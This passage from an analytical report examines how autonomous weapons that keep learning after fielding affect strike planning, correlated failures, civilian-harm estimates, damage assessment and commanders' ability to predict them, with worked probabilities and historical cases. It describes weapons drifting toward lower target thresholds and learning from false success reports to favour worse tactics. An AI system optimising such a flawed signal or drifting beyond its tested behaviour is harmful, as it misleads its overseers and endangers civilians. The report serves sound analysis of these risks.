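This is below 95 per cent, so the planner needs a fourth missile, which raises the chance of success to 96.9 per cent. Good and bad lessons don't balance out because three missiles, each with a 0.7 chance of success, would already succeed 97.3 per cent of the time. Good lessons can add less than 3 points to that, while bad lessons take away almost 10.

| Missiles sent | Independent | All from one batch | Split between two batches |
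|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The difference grows as the requirement gets stricter. For a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a planner needs six independent missiles or nine from one batch. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole batch has learned something that makes every missile fail, adding more missiles from that batch cannot raise the chance of success above 90 per cent.

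Shared lessons also make the results of a large strike more variable. A planner who sends one missile at each of ten radars expects seven successes whether the missiles are independent or come from one batch. But the chance of five or fewer successes is 15 per cent with independent missiles and 31 per cent with a single batch, because the batch tends to destroy either about nine radars or about five.

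Weapons that have all learned the same mistake may miss together, and a planner who looks only at the expected number of successes would not notice this risk. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) still assumes that weapons miss independently. Its basic formula chooses the allocation with the highest expected damage, and it multiplies together the chances that each weapon in a salvo will miss. Multiplying them is reasonable only if each weapon misses for its own reasons, such as a gust of wind.

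### Shared faults in weapons that do not learn

Military analysts knew about this problem long before weapons could learn. Davis's *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models* describes a 1970s debate about whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Each Soviet missile carried several warheads. When a warhead failed to arrive, the missile was usually the cause, so all the warheads on it failed together. Analysts therefore often assumed that an attacker would "cross-target", aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo.

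Davis gives a reliability of 85 per cent and a 65 per cent chance that a working warhead destroys its silo. If all the unreliability came from the missile, two warheads from different missiles would destroy a silo 80 per cent of the time, and two from the same missile 75 per cent. The chance could not exceed 85 per cent, however many warheads came from one missile.

American missile defence relies on similar calculations. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the claim that the system protecting the United States had an effectiveness in the "high 90s" of per cent rested on firing four interceptors at each incoming missile. If interceptors fail independently, each needs only a 58 per cent chance of success for four to reach 97 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) says it is not completely realistic to assume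 that failures are uncorrelated. The group's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an interceptor that reportedly failed a test because of a battery problem apparently common to all interceptors of two types. Earlier tests, under easier conditions, had not revealed the problem.

The same software failure can occur across a whole fleet. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) describes how eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He contrasts this with human error, where one soldier may make a terrible mistake but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one.

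Locked weapons, which don't learn once fielded, can have shared faults too, but repeated use gives people a chance to find and fix them. Weapons that pool what they learn can develop a new shared fault overnight, after their last test.

### Mixing batches

Cross-targeting would also work for learning weapons. If the planner takes one missile from each of three batches, and how well one batch has learned is independent of how well the others have, the chance of success returns to 97.3 per cent.

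Batches are rarely that independent, because they may have started from the same software or met the same enemy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models and share those models' weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The versions still had substantial failures in common.

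A similar limit applies in finance, where *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that when a fleet of agents shares one model, adding agents cannot remove the risk of a shock to that model. It recommends using different models and dividing the fleet into separate segments. The same remedies make sense for weapons, although an enemy deliberately looks for shared weaknesses and most market shocks are not deliberate.

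The planner can also send one missile, check the result and then decide what to send next. Missile defence analysts call this shoot-look-shoot, and *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) compares it with firing everything at once. Looking between shots saves missiles, and with a learning batch it also gives evidence of how well the batch has learned. If the first missile fails, the probability that the batch has learned badly rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and the next missile's chance of success drops from 70 to 57 per cent. After two failures, that chance is 52 per cent. A missile from an unrelated batch still has a 70 per cent chance, so the backup should come from a different batch or be a different type of weapon.

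This takes time, and someone must be able to tell whether the missile succeeded. In the invented strike, friendly aircraft need the radar gone by 06:00. A planner who wants to check the result first has to start earlier, which may warn the enemy.

### Exact plans, envelopes and rehearsal

When a weapon keeps changing, planning for the full range of its possible behaviour is safer than relying on an exact forecast, but it means reserving more space for longer. Suppose a missile on an exact route needs a corridor 2 kilometres wide for five minutes, while one that may choose its own detours needs 10 kilometres for 20 minutes. The second corridor is five times as wide and is reserved for four times as long, so other aircraft lose 20 times as much airspace. That may matter little over open sea, but it could be unacceptable over a crowded front line.

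Planners can combine the two approaches. In the radar strike, the other units depend on the missile's arrival time more than on its route. The planner could let the missile choose its path within the corridor but require it to arrive at 06:00, circling if it is early. The planner would have to launch it early enough for the longest possible detour.

The bombs in AFRL's test had another kind of envelope, an approved list of "plays" to which their choices were limited. Each play is a set pattern of group behaviour that becomes available under certain conditions. A planner can check every play on the list against the map without knowing which one the bombs will choose. The list would stay the same if the bombs learned which play works best, but not if they learned a new play.

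The weapon that carries the software also affects how much an error matters. Scharre compares HARM, a missile that homes in on radars and flies for about four and a half minutes, with Harpy, a loitering weapon that can search for more than two and a half hours. If both carried a seeker that had learned to mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar, Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find such a transmitter.

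Rehearsal can reveal some changes in a weapon's behaviour before a mission, but only if planners use the version of it they will fly. In AFRL's test, the bombs on the aircraft had the wrong software load, so a rehearsal with the correct software would have gone well without showing how those bombs would behave.

If a weapon learns during a rehearsal, the rehearsal creates a new version of it. Planners can avoid launching a version they haven't rehearsed with by using a copy in the rehearsal and freezing the original until launch. If they let missiles learn from each other after the rehearsal, they will have rehearsed with an outdated version.

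Even a few simulations can help a planner judge a batch. Suppose the planner runs ten realistic simulations of the strike and uses the batch only if at least eight succeed. A good batch passes 93 per cent of the time and a bad one about 5 per cent. Passing raises the chance that the batch is good from 50 to 94 per cent, and three missiles from it then have a 99.2 per cent chance of destroying the radar. Passing the test therefore improves the chance of success more than adding a fourth missile would. But ten simulations can't rule out rare failures, and they are useless if they omit the conditions in which the batch has learned to fail.

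### Different versions in one force

Using weapons that have learned different behaviours protects against them all failing in the same way, but makes them harder to coordinate. If half the missiles have learned to approach a radar from the north and half from the south, their paths may cross. If one air defence battery has learned to treat a certain small drone as a threat and its neighbour has not, a planner cannot rely on either to cover the other's sector in the usual way.

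The number of combinations also grows quickly. If three allies have four versions each, the 12 versions form 66 pairs that might interfere with each other. A hundred drones that have each learned separately form 4,950 pairs, more than anyone could rehearse.

Allied forces have trouble coordinating even when their machines do not learn. CNA (2017), an American military research organisation, reports that persistent problems in making advanced systems work together already reduce effectiveness and increase the risk to friendly forces and civilians. It says these problems could be worse with autonomous systems. Scharre recounts two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which people and machines on the same side misread each other, although none of the machines was learning. A Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet, and the next day an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar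 that had locked onto his aircraft.

Allies would need to tell each other which versions of a weapon they hold and what those versions have learned. They may be reluctant, because what the weapons have learned could reveal secret sensors or intelligence. Allies don't fully agree even on written procedures. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, begins with a list of national reservations, including Belgian concerns about some of the definitions.

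A sensible compromise is to use one version within a group that has to coordinate closely and a different version for its backup. The missiles attacking the radar together would then behave alike, and a shared fault would be less likely to disable the reserve. The groups would need to fly in separate airspace or at different times so that they are unlikely to interfere with each other.

### Systems that learn from one another

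Two learning systems can fail together even if each works well alone. Suppose two friendly drones can each use either of two radio channels, and each has learned to switch channels after interference. Both start on channel 1 and interfere with each other, so both switch to channel 2. They interfere again and both switch back, so neither gets a message through. A test with one drone would not reveal the problem.

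An enemy that adapts can also make test results misleading. Suppose a drone can fly to its target by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy has one missile launcher that can block either. The drone has learned to take the route that the launcher did not block last time. If the launcher always blocks the north, the drone loses at most one mission before it switches to the south and gets through every time. If the launcher instead moves after each mission to the route the drone has just used, the drone gets through only on every second mission. Tests against a stationary launcher would therefore suggest a success rate near 100 per cent, while the rate against this enemy is 50 per cent.

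This example is easy to forecast because both rules are simple and known. In war, neither side would show the other its rules, and there would be many more than two systems.

In the best-known real example, which comes from finance, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes on 6 May 2010. Scharre recounts the official explanation, that one automated program sold shares unusually fast and other trading programs reacted to the sales. Researchers and other officials have since disputed how the fall started, but the programs at least made it worse. Stock exchanges can now halt trading when prices drop too quickly, but armies at war have no comparable authority that can stop both sides.

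Using different models doesn't fully solve this problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves that a fleet can face a common risk even if every agent has a different model and suffers separate shocks. This happens when how strongly the agents react to one another depends on their surroundings. Something similar could happen to drones that mostly ignore each other in quiet conditions but follow each other closely under heavy jamming. If one drone then took a wrong turn, the rest might follow it.

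Simulation can show some of these interactions before a mission. In GhostPlay, a military simulation described in *Are You REDy?*, software for each side learns to counter the other's latest successful tactics. This produces many more kinds of scenario than a scripted enemy does. The simulation could help planners find weaknesses, but a real enemy may learn by different rules. Wood and colleagues add that the methods behind GhostPlay may produce behaviour that people cannot understand at all.

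### Unpredictable to whom?

A military has good reason not to let its weapons become too predictable, because an enemy can exploit their regular behaviour to trick them. Scharre calls this "behavioural hacking". For example, an enemy that knows a drone always attacks the strongest radar signal can lure it to an empty field with a cheap transmitter. A drone that learns to vary its choices is harder to deceive, but it may also be harder for its own side to predict.

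Davis gives a simple example of how predictability can hurt a defender. Ten perfect interceptors defend ten targets against ten perfect missiles. If the enemy knows that the defender assigns one interceptor to each target, it can send two missiles at each of five targets and destroy all five.

The defender can do better by choosing at random. Suppose it rolls a die in secret. On a 1 or 2 it assigns one interceptor to each target, and on any other number it assigns two interceptors to each of five randomly chosen targets. The enemy will then destroy no more than 3.3 targets on average, however it divides its missiles.

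Headquarters can tell the defender's own forces the result of the roll, so behaviour can be unpredictable to the enemy and still predictable to one's own side. Planners could do the same for the cruise missiles by testing five routes, choosing one at random just before launch and telling only the units that need to know.

In-service learning doesn't automatically offer the same advantage. If communications fail, headquarters may not know what a weapon has learned. The enemy may have a better idea, because it was present at the encounters the weapon learned from. An enemy that fed the weapon misleading data might even predict its behaviour better than its owner can.

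Choosing at random among tested options fails if none of them works, which may happen when a jammer meets an unfamiliar radar. Learning during the mission may then be the only remedy. If the enemy is only exploiting a known pattern in the weapon's behaviour, a secret random choice among tested options is usually better, because the test evidence still applies and the rest of the plan does not have to change.

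Militaries may also make little use of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. In a separate 2017 study, CNA listed the unpredictability of autonomous systems among the problems that the US military did not sufficiently appreciate. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders would probably limit autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to missions such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. It cites the risk of escalation and the lack of transparency in advanced AI models.

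### What exercises have tested

Published war games with autonomous weapons don't show how much learning affects the accuracy of a plan. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game in which American and Russian companies fought with robotic vehicles. After discussing the vehicles' limits with engineers, players changed how they used them. They also identified capabilities that commanders would need to understand fully to use the vehicles properly. The game did not measure how well anyone predicted what a vehicle would do.

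Another RAND war game, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), let players choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. This supports the concern about machines reacting to each other, but the result comes from one game and concerns speed rather than learning.

In the last flight test of AFRL's communicating bombs, in May 2021, two F-16s released six of them, and AFRL (2021) reported that the test met all three of its objectives. Meeting those objectives does not show that planners could have forecast each bomb's behaviour. The bombs also chose from approved plays rather than learning new ones.

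An exercise could measure how learning affects planners' forecasts. Before each mission, planners would record their forecasts of the route, arrival time and chance of success for a locked weapon and for one that had been learning. Comparing the forecasts with the results over several weeks would show whether forecasts for the learning weapon were less accurate, by how much, and whether rehearsal with the current version helped.

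## How does learning affect damage estimates?

Learning can change what a weapon attacks, and where, when and how often, but not how its warhead explodes. American forecasts of civilian harm leave out most of these changes because they assume that weapons work as designed. A weapon that learns from mistaken damage reports after its strikes can come to prefer tactics that work badly. The evidence comes from US procedures, calculation, and two bombing campaigns whose results are still disputed, over Kosovo in 1999 and Iran in 2026. There is no public sign that any weapon in either campaign learned from its strikes.

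### How analysts forecast harm to civilians

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the American method in unusual detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) now train analysts on a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

A joint technical group publishes tables that give each weapon a *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which it poses an unacceptable risk to civilians or their buildings. For people standing in the open, the limit is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. The radius covers the reach of the warhead's effects and two kinds of error. Delivery error is how far from the aim point the weapon may land, and target location error is how far the target may be from its recorded position. Analysts express each as the radius of a circle that contains 90 per cent of cases, and combine them:

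total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

A delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres combine to give a total error of 10 metres. If the warhead's fragments are dangerous out to 90 metres, a simplified estimate of the radius is 100 metres.

Analysts measure this distance outwards from the target. If they find no civilian building or other protected object within it, they rate the risk as low and the strike can go ahead under stated conditions. If they find one, they move to a more detailed level of analysis, where they may plan for the warhead to explode underground or choose a different weapon. At the fifth and last level, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

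The method does not account for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, crews who change how they deliver the weapon, passing cars or secondary explosions. These omissions are easier to accept for a locked weapon, because earlier tests show roughly how it flies and where it hits. A learning weapon may have changed its delivery tactics without malfunctioning, but the analyst would still use the same radius from the table.

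### Three chances multiplied together

Planners also forecast whether a strike will damage its intended target. That forecast has three parts:

chance of success = chance of choosing the correct target × chance of arriving × chance of damage on arrival

A damage estimate depends on what counts as damage. The US Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* includes example damage criteria for aircraft. Planners need such criteria because a bomb may ground one aircraft for a day and destroy another.

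Suppose a loitering weapon chooses the correct target 99 per cent of the time, reaches it 90 per cent of the time and destroys it in 80 per cent of arrivals, so its overall chance of success is 71.3 per cent. Over a month, it learns to dodge gunfire, which raises the chance of arrival to 93 per cent. It also learns to accept more doubtful objects as targets, which lowers the chance of a correct choice to 97 per cent. The overall chance of success rises to 72.2 per cent. A commander who saw only that figure would think the weapon had improved, although it now chooses the wrong target three times as often.

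The explosive and casing stay the same, but the damage they do also depends on where the weapon hits and from which direction.

| What learning changes | Effect on the intended target | Effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The weapon may attack something else | Harm may occur where no analyst has looked |
| Aim point | The weapon may hit a stronger or weaker part | The hazard area moves |
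| Direction of approach | The warhead may meet a thicker wall | Fragments, which mostly fly forward, may head towards a house |
| Time of attack | The target may have left | A street that was empty at night may be full |
| Number of attacks | The force may destroy more targets | There are more chances of a mistake |

A new aim point can matter more than a modest loss of accuracy. Suppose a school stands 120 metres from the planned aim point on a warehouse, outside the 100-metre radius. If learning increased the weapon's delivery error from 6 to 15 metres, total error would rise to 17 metres and the radius to 107, so the school would still be outside. But if the weapon has learned to aim for loading doors, and this warehouse's doors are 30 metres nearer the school, the school is only 90 metres from the new aim point, inside the radius, and the low rating is wrong.

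Under the American procedure for moving targets, analysts may draw the radius around each nearby civilian building instead of around the target, because they can't know exactly where a vehicle will be when the weapon hits it. A strike inside any of those circles would need further analysis. Planners could forbid a learning weapon from choosing an aim point inside the same circles. This would work only if learning cannot alter the ban and jamming does not cause errors in the weapon's estimate of its position.

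### A small rise in wrong targets

Even a small change in target choice can matter a great deal over a campaign. If a weapon attacks the wrong target in a share p of its engagements, and each engagement is independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in n engagements is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon makes a wrong attack in 1 per cent of engagements, the chance of at least one wrong attack over 40 engagements is 33 per cent. If learning raises the rate to 3 per cent, that chance becomes 70 per cent, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.4 to 1.2.

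Learning can also increase the number of attacks. A weapon that finds targets faster might make 60 attacks instead of 40 in the same period. Even if its rate of wrong attacks stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong attack would rise from 33 to 45 per cent.

If weapons share what they learn, wrong attacks will tend to cluster. Suppose the whole fleet is equally likely to have a wrong-attack rate of 1 per cent or 5 per cent, which keeps the average at 3 per cent. The chance of at least one wrong attack falls to 60 per cent, but the chance of four or more rises from 3 to 7 per cent.

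If learning led a weapon to attack the wrong target more often, the collateral damage estimate would not show it. Suppose analysts expect each attack on a correct target to harm 0.05 civilians on average, and each attack on a wrong target harms five. If 1 per cent of attacks are on wrong targets, 40 engagements harm about four civilians, half of them in wrong attacks. At 3 per cent, the total is about eight. The official estimate stays at two in both cases, because analysts begin by confirming that somebody has identified the target correctly.

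Misidentification is already the main problem with weapons that don't learn. A footnote in the 2015 instruction states that it causes most collateral damage incidents. A learning recogniser could therefore worsen the most common cause of civilian harm even if every table of warhead effects remained correct. The change would also be slow to detect from field results. By the same kind of calculation as for drift, assessors would need more than 200 engagements to tell a 3 per cent misidentification rate from a 1 per cent rate, and they would have to recognise each wrong attack.

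### What assessors look for after a strike

American doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. Analysts start with physical damage, such as a collapsed roof. They then judge whether the target still works, for instance whether the radar under the roof can transmit. Finally, they consider the wider system, including whether the enemy's other radars can cover the gap. Separately, they ask whether the weapon performed as expected and whether to strike again.

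The first evidence of damage to arrive is often the least reliable. A pilot can report an explosion within minutes, but cloud may delay satellite images, and it may be impossible to inspect the site until the war ends. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, assessors required video from the aircraft or other imagery to support a pilot's claim. After the war, the CIA and others counted wrecked vehicles in photographs from U-2 spy planes.

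Assessors can make two kinds of error. In a *false success*, they report that a strike destroyed a target that survived, so the enemy keeps a weapon that planners think is gone. In a *missed success*, they fail to recognise that a strike worked. The military may then bomb the place again, which wastes weapons and endangers anyone nearby.

### How many tanks did NATO destroy in Kosovo?

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to stop its army's operations in Kosovo. On 10 June, as the bombing ended, the US Defense Department said the campaign had destroyed 122 tanks, 222 armoured personnel carriers, and 454 artillery pieces and mortars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*.

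Investigators then spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. In September, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, published a lower count, which a British minister later summarised for Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Clark's team concluded that the bombing had destroyed or damaged 93 tanks and self-propelled guns. The team had physical evidence that 26 of those were destroyed.

In May 2000 Newsweek published much smaller figures from what it called a suppressed US Air Force report. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* gives them as 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. According to The Independent, the Air Force report listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed".

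| Count | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 122 destroyed | 222 destroyed | 454 destroyed |
| NATO, September 1999: destroyed or damaged | 93, including self-propelled guns | Not in the minister's summary | See tanks |
| NATO, September 1999: physical evidence of destruction | 14 | Not in the minister's summary | 12 self-propelled guns |
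| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Commander of the Serbian forces, 1999 | 13 | | |

Newsweek reported 14 wrecked tanks, and NATO had physical evidence for the same number. They disagreed about the other 67 vehicles that Clark's team counted as hit using sources other than a wreck on the ground.

Air & Space Forces Magazine (2000), which the Air Force Association publishes, replied that Newsweek had obtained a working draft and that nobody had suppressed anything. The magazine also points out that the 200-person study team applied tougher criteria than assessors had in 1991. In an exchange of letters (Barry and Aubin), Newsweek's John Barry answered that NATO analysts reckoned they had watched perhaps 90 per cent of the Serb withdrawal and had found only a few damaged vehicles in the imagery. If all 67 had gone home damaged, the analysts should have had about 60 in view. Barry's objection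 is hard to dismiss, although some damage may not have been visible from above, and crews may have repaired or scrapped some vehicles before the withdrawal.

Whichever side is right, the first count was much too high. At least 12 of the 93 vehicles in NATO's revised count were guns, so by that count the bombing hit at most 81 tanks, and at least 41 of the 122 tank claims, about a third, were wrong. If only the 14 wrecks count, 89 per cent of the claims lack support. If a learning system had used the June claims as feedback, between about a third and nine-tenths of the tank "successes" it learned from would have been wrong.

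### Counting Iran's launchers

Such disputes continue despite better sensors. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, with missiles and their launchers among the main targets. A month later, US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, according to Cyprus Mail's *US can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (2026). Strikes had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. Estimates of Iran's prewar stock ranged from 2,500 to about 6,000 missiles, and one senior US official doubted there would ever be an accurate number.

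Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues at CNN reported that by early April US intelligence considered roughly half of Iran's launchers intact. That figure may have included launchers Iran could not reach. Ynet's *US intelligence* gives an Israeli estimate of about 25 per cent operational, but that estimate excludes buried launchers.

Estimates of Iran's remaining launchers depend on whether trapped launchers count as lost. According to earlier Israeli figures, which Digitpatrox reproduces, Israel believed it had destroyed about 200 of an estimated 470 launchers and trapped another 80 by hitting tunnel entrances. On these figures, Iran had 40 per cent of its launchers left if the trapped ones count as lost, or 57 per cent if they count as intact.

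Ynet (2026) reported on 4 April that Iranian forces had dug trapped launchers out of sites that first assessments described as heavily damaged, and put them back into use. In May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), classified assessments found that Iran still fielded about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. American commanders, short of bunker-busting bombs, had often chosen to seal entrances rather than destroy whole sites. A White House spokesperson disputed the findings and said that Iran's military had been "crushed".

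The same assessments put Iran's remaining missiles at about 70 per cent of the pre-war stock. If that is right, most of the third whose fate was uncertain had survived. Even the third confirmed destroyed may have been a slight overestimate, since the missing 30 per cent also includes missiles that Iran fired. However, Iran may have built new missiles in the meantime, and nobody outside Iran knew how many it had at the start.

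There is no firm answer because the number of missiles Iran started with is unknown. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that US officials thought Iran still had up to 2,500 missiles after the strikes. That figure implies Iran had lost none if the lowest pre-war estimate was right, and 58 per cent if the highest was.

An assessment of the physical damage to a sealed tunnel can be correct on the day and still poorly predict whether the launcher inside will fire again. A weapon that learned overnight would have learned from the early reports, before anyone saw the launchers come out. Developers who retrain a weapon themselves can at least wait for later evidence.

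### Learning from false successes

Suppose a weapon can attack missile launchers in two ways. With tactic A, it hits launchers in the open, where a drone can usually see a surviving launcher drive off. With tactic B, it hits tunnel entrances, where falling rock hides the result. A strike succeeds if the launcher does not fire for a month, but the weapon receives its damage report the next morning.

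Tactic A truly succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and assessors report 10 per cent of its failures as successes. Tactic B succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, but assessors report 60 per cent of its failures as successes. If they recognise every true success, the reported rate for each tactic is

reported success = true success + (1 − true success) × share of failures reported as successes

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
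|---|---|---|
| True successes per 100 attacks | 60 | 30 |
| Failures reported as successes | 4 | 42 |
| Reported successes per 100 attacks | 64 | 72 |

A weapon that follows its reports will choose B. Its reported success rate then rises from 64 to 72 per cent while its true rate falls by half. The reported rate also misleads the planner, who will send too few weapons.

More experience makes the wrong choice more likely, because the reporting errors all favour tactic B and so don't average out as bad luck would. After 100 attacks with each tactic, B has the better reported record about nine times in ten. After 1,000 attacks with each, it almost always does.

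The weapon can go wrong without enemy deception, but deception could make its errors worse. If a burning decoy looks like a burning launcher, a tactic that finds many decoys will produce many reports of success. Newsweek reported hundreds of wrecked cars, trucks and decoys in Kosovo.

Assessors can correct the figures if they know how often they report failures as successes:

true success = (reported success − false-success rate) ÷ (1 − false-success rate)

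For B, this gives (0.72 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or 30 per cent. A rough estimate of the false-success rate is often enough to rank the tactics. If the assessors know A's figures, they will rank them correctly as long as they estimate B's false-success rate at more than 30 per cent, which is half its real value.

Planners could estimate the rate of false reports by rechecking a sample of reported successes a month later. In a sample of 20 for each tactic, they would expect about 12 false reports for B and about one for A. The weapon should not learn from the morning reports until the check is finished, because it may drop the better tactic before then. This delay removes some of the speed that makes in-service learning attractive.

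### When software judges the damage

Militaries have reason to automate damage assessment because analysts cannot examine every strike site. Knight (2022) wrote *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* in response to a request for research that could help automate the assessment of physical damage. Software for this task typically compares images from before and after a strike and labels each object as intact, damaged or destroyed.

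The recent adoption of AI is easier to document than how often it mistakes a surviving launcher for a destroyed one. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that Maven, an American system that uses AI to analyse imagery and other intelligence, has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles American imagery intelligence, has also started to accredit AI models, in its first attempt at common criteria for their accuracy and reliability across the agencies that use them. Neither the number of users nor the existence of criteria indicates how often such errors occur.

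In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Current models may be much better. Recognising a tank is also a different task from judging whether a hit has disabled it.

Planners also can't judge from a single accuracy figure how far to trust reports of destroyed targets, because those reports are less reliable when most attacks fail. Suppose software recognises 90 per cent of destroyed launchers and wrongly labels 10 per cent of surviving ones as destroyed. If a tactic destroys 60 out of 100 launchers, the software reports 58 as destroyed, and 4 of those reports are false. If a tactic destroys only 10, the software is just as accurate overall, but it reports 18 as destroyed, and 9 of those reports are false.

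If the software's error rates were the same for both tactics, it would report success rates of 58 per cent for A and 34 per cent for B, and the weapon would still correctly favour A. But the weapon could favour the worse tactic if the error rates differed, as they probably would between a launcher in the open and a tunnel under rubble. Developers therefore need to measure false successes separately for each tactic and type of target.

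Planners also need a reliable standard to test damage-assessment software against. Scoring it against labels from human analysts only measures how well it imitates them, including any shared habit of treating a sealed tunnel as a destroyed site. Connecting the software directly to a learning weapon would add another risk, because the weapon would repeat whatever produced the label "destroyed", which might be a large fire beside the launcher.

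### Did the weapon change, or did the target?

When a strike goes wrong, assessors have to find out why before they can predict what the next one will do. If the weapon learns, they need records of its internal state as well as images of the damage.

The invented weapon from earlier illustrates what such records can reveal. It originally attacked objects scored above 0.80. Suppose its threshold has drifted down to 0.72, and it attacks a farm lorry.

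| Score in the log | What the tested version would have done | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Held fire | Learning lowered the threshold too far |
| 0.86 | Attacked | The lorry looked like a target, or the recogniser was flawed from the start |
| 0.60 | Held fire, as the current version should have | A fault, or an incorrect log |

Without the score and the threshold, all three cases look the same from above. If the recogniser itself learns, the score may have changed too, so engineers need the raw sensor data. They can run the data through a saved copy of the tested version and a copy of the version that flew. If only the version that flew attacks the lorry, learning is the likely cause. If both attack it, engineers should look at the target, the surroundings or the original training. If neither does, they should suspect a hardware fault or missing data.

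A useful record would therefore include:

- the software version, learned parameters and stored memory at launch, and any later changes
- the sensor data, the objects the weapon considered and the score it gave each one
- the planned and chosen aim points, with the route, direction of approach, fuze setting and time of impact
- signs of jamming, and the weapon's own estimate of its position
- every damage report the weapon learned from, who or what produced it, and any later correction

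Engineers can use the record of damage reports to undo what weapons learned from a false report. If assessors discover in May that a success reported in March did not happen, engineers can find every weapon that learned from that report and restore each to an earlier version.

Assessors also need time-stamped evidence about the target. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* describes how Iran dispersed its launchers and moved them between sites. If a missile hits bare ground, its aim may have been off, or the launcher may have left ten minutes earlier. An image could show which happened if it was taken just before impact rather than the previous day.

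A weapon usually destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them first, perhaps while being jammed. It could send a short identifier for its current parameters before launch, and in flight it could send its chosen aim point and the score that led to that choice. Engineers could then at least match the strike to a saved version. If the weapon kept learning after its last transmission, they would have no copy of the version that made the attack.

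## Can commanders anticipate a system that keeps changing?

Commanders can plan with a changing system if it stays within its limits and somebody tells them what has changed. They cannot rely on noticing changes themselves, because people in experiments often miss even large ones. An update that improves a machine can make its crew less effective if the machine starts making mistakes where the crew doesn't look for them. Most of this evidence comes from civilian experiments with students and online workers. The best-known wartime case, the Patriot shootings of 2003, involved a system that did not learn.

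### How experience goes out of date

Crews build a *mental model* of a machine, a picture of what it will do next, by watching it succeed and fail. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people using an automatic translator gradually got better at asking for a new translation only when they needed one.

A change to a weapon can make its crew's knowledge of its errors harmful. Suppose a drone's recogniser misidentifies 10 of every 100 vehicles, always at dusk. The crew knows this and checks every target at dusk by eye, so no mistake leads to an attack. An update then raises the recogniser's accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent, but its mistakes, now 7 in every 100, all happen in snow. The crew still checks only at dusk, so all seven lead to wrong attacks.

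A long record can hide a recent drop in a weapon's performance. If a weapon succeeds in 90 per cent of its first 200 engagements and 60 per cent of the next 20, its overall success rate is still 87 per cent, so a commander who judges it by its whole record would barely notice the drop.

### When a better machine makes a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have learned. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the underlying experiment, in which online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead ask for the right answer, which earned nothing.

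Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. For another, the update only removed mistakes, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third, the update introduced new mistakes, and these workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

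Under these payments, a worker who knows that Marvin fails on all blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects, earns 3.2 cents per object. If an update moves all the mistakes to other objects and the worker carries on as before, earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin now makes fewer mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

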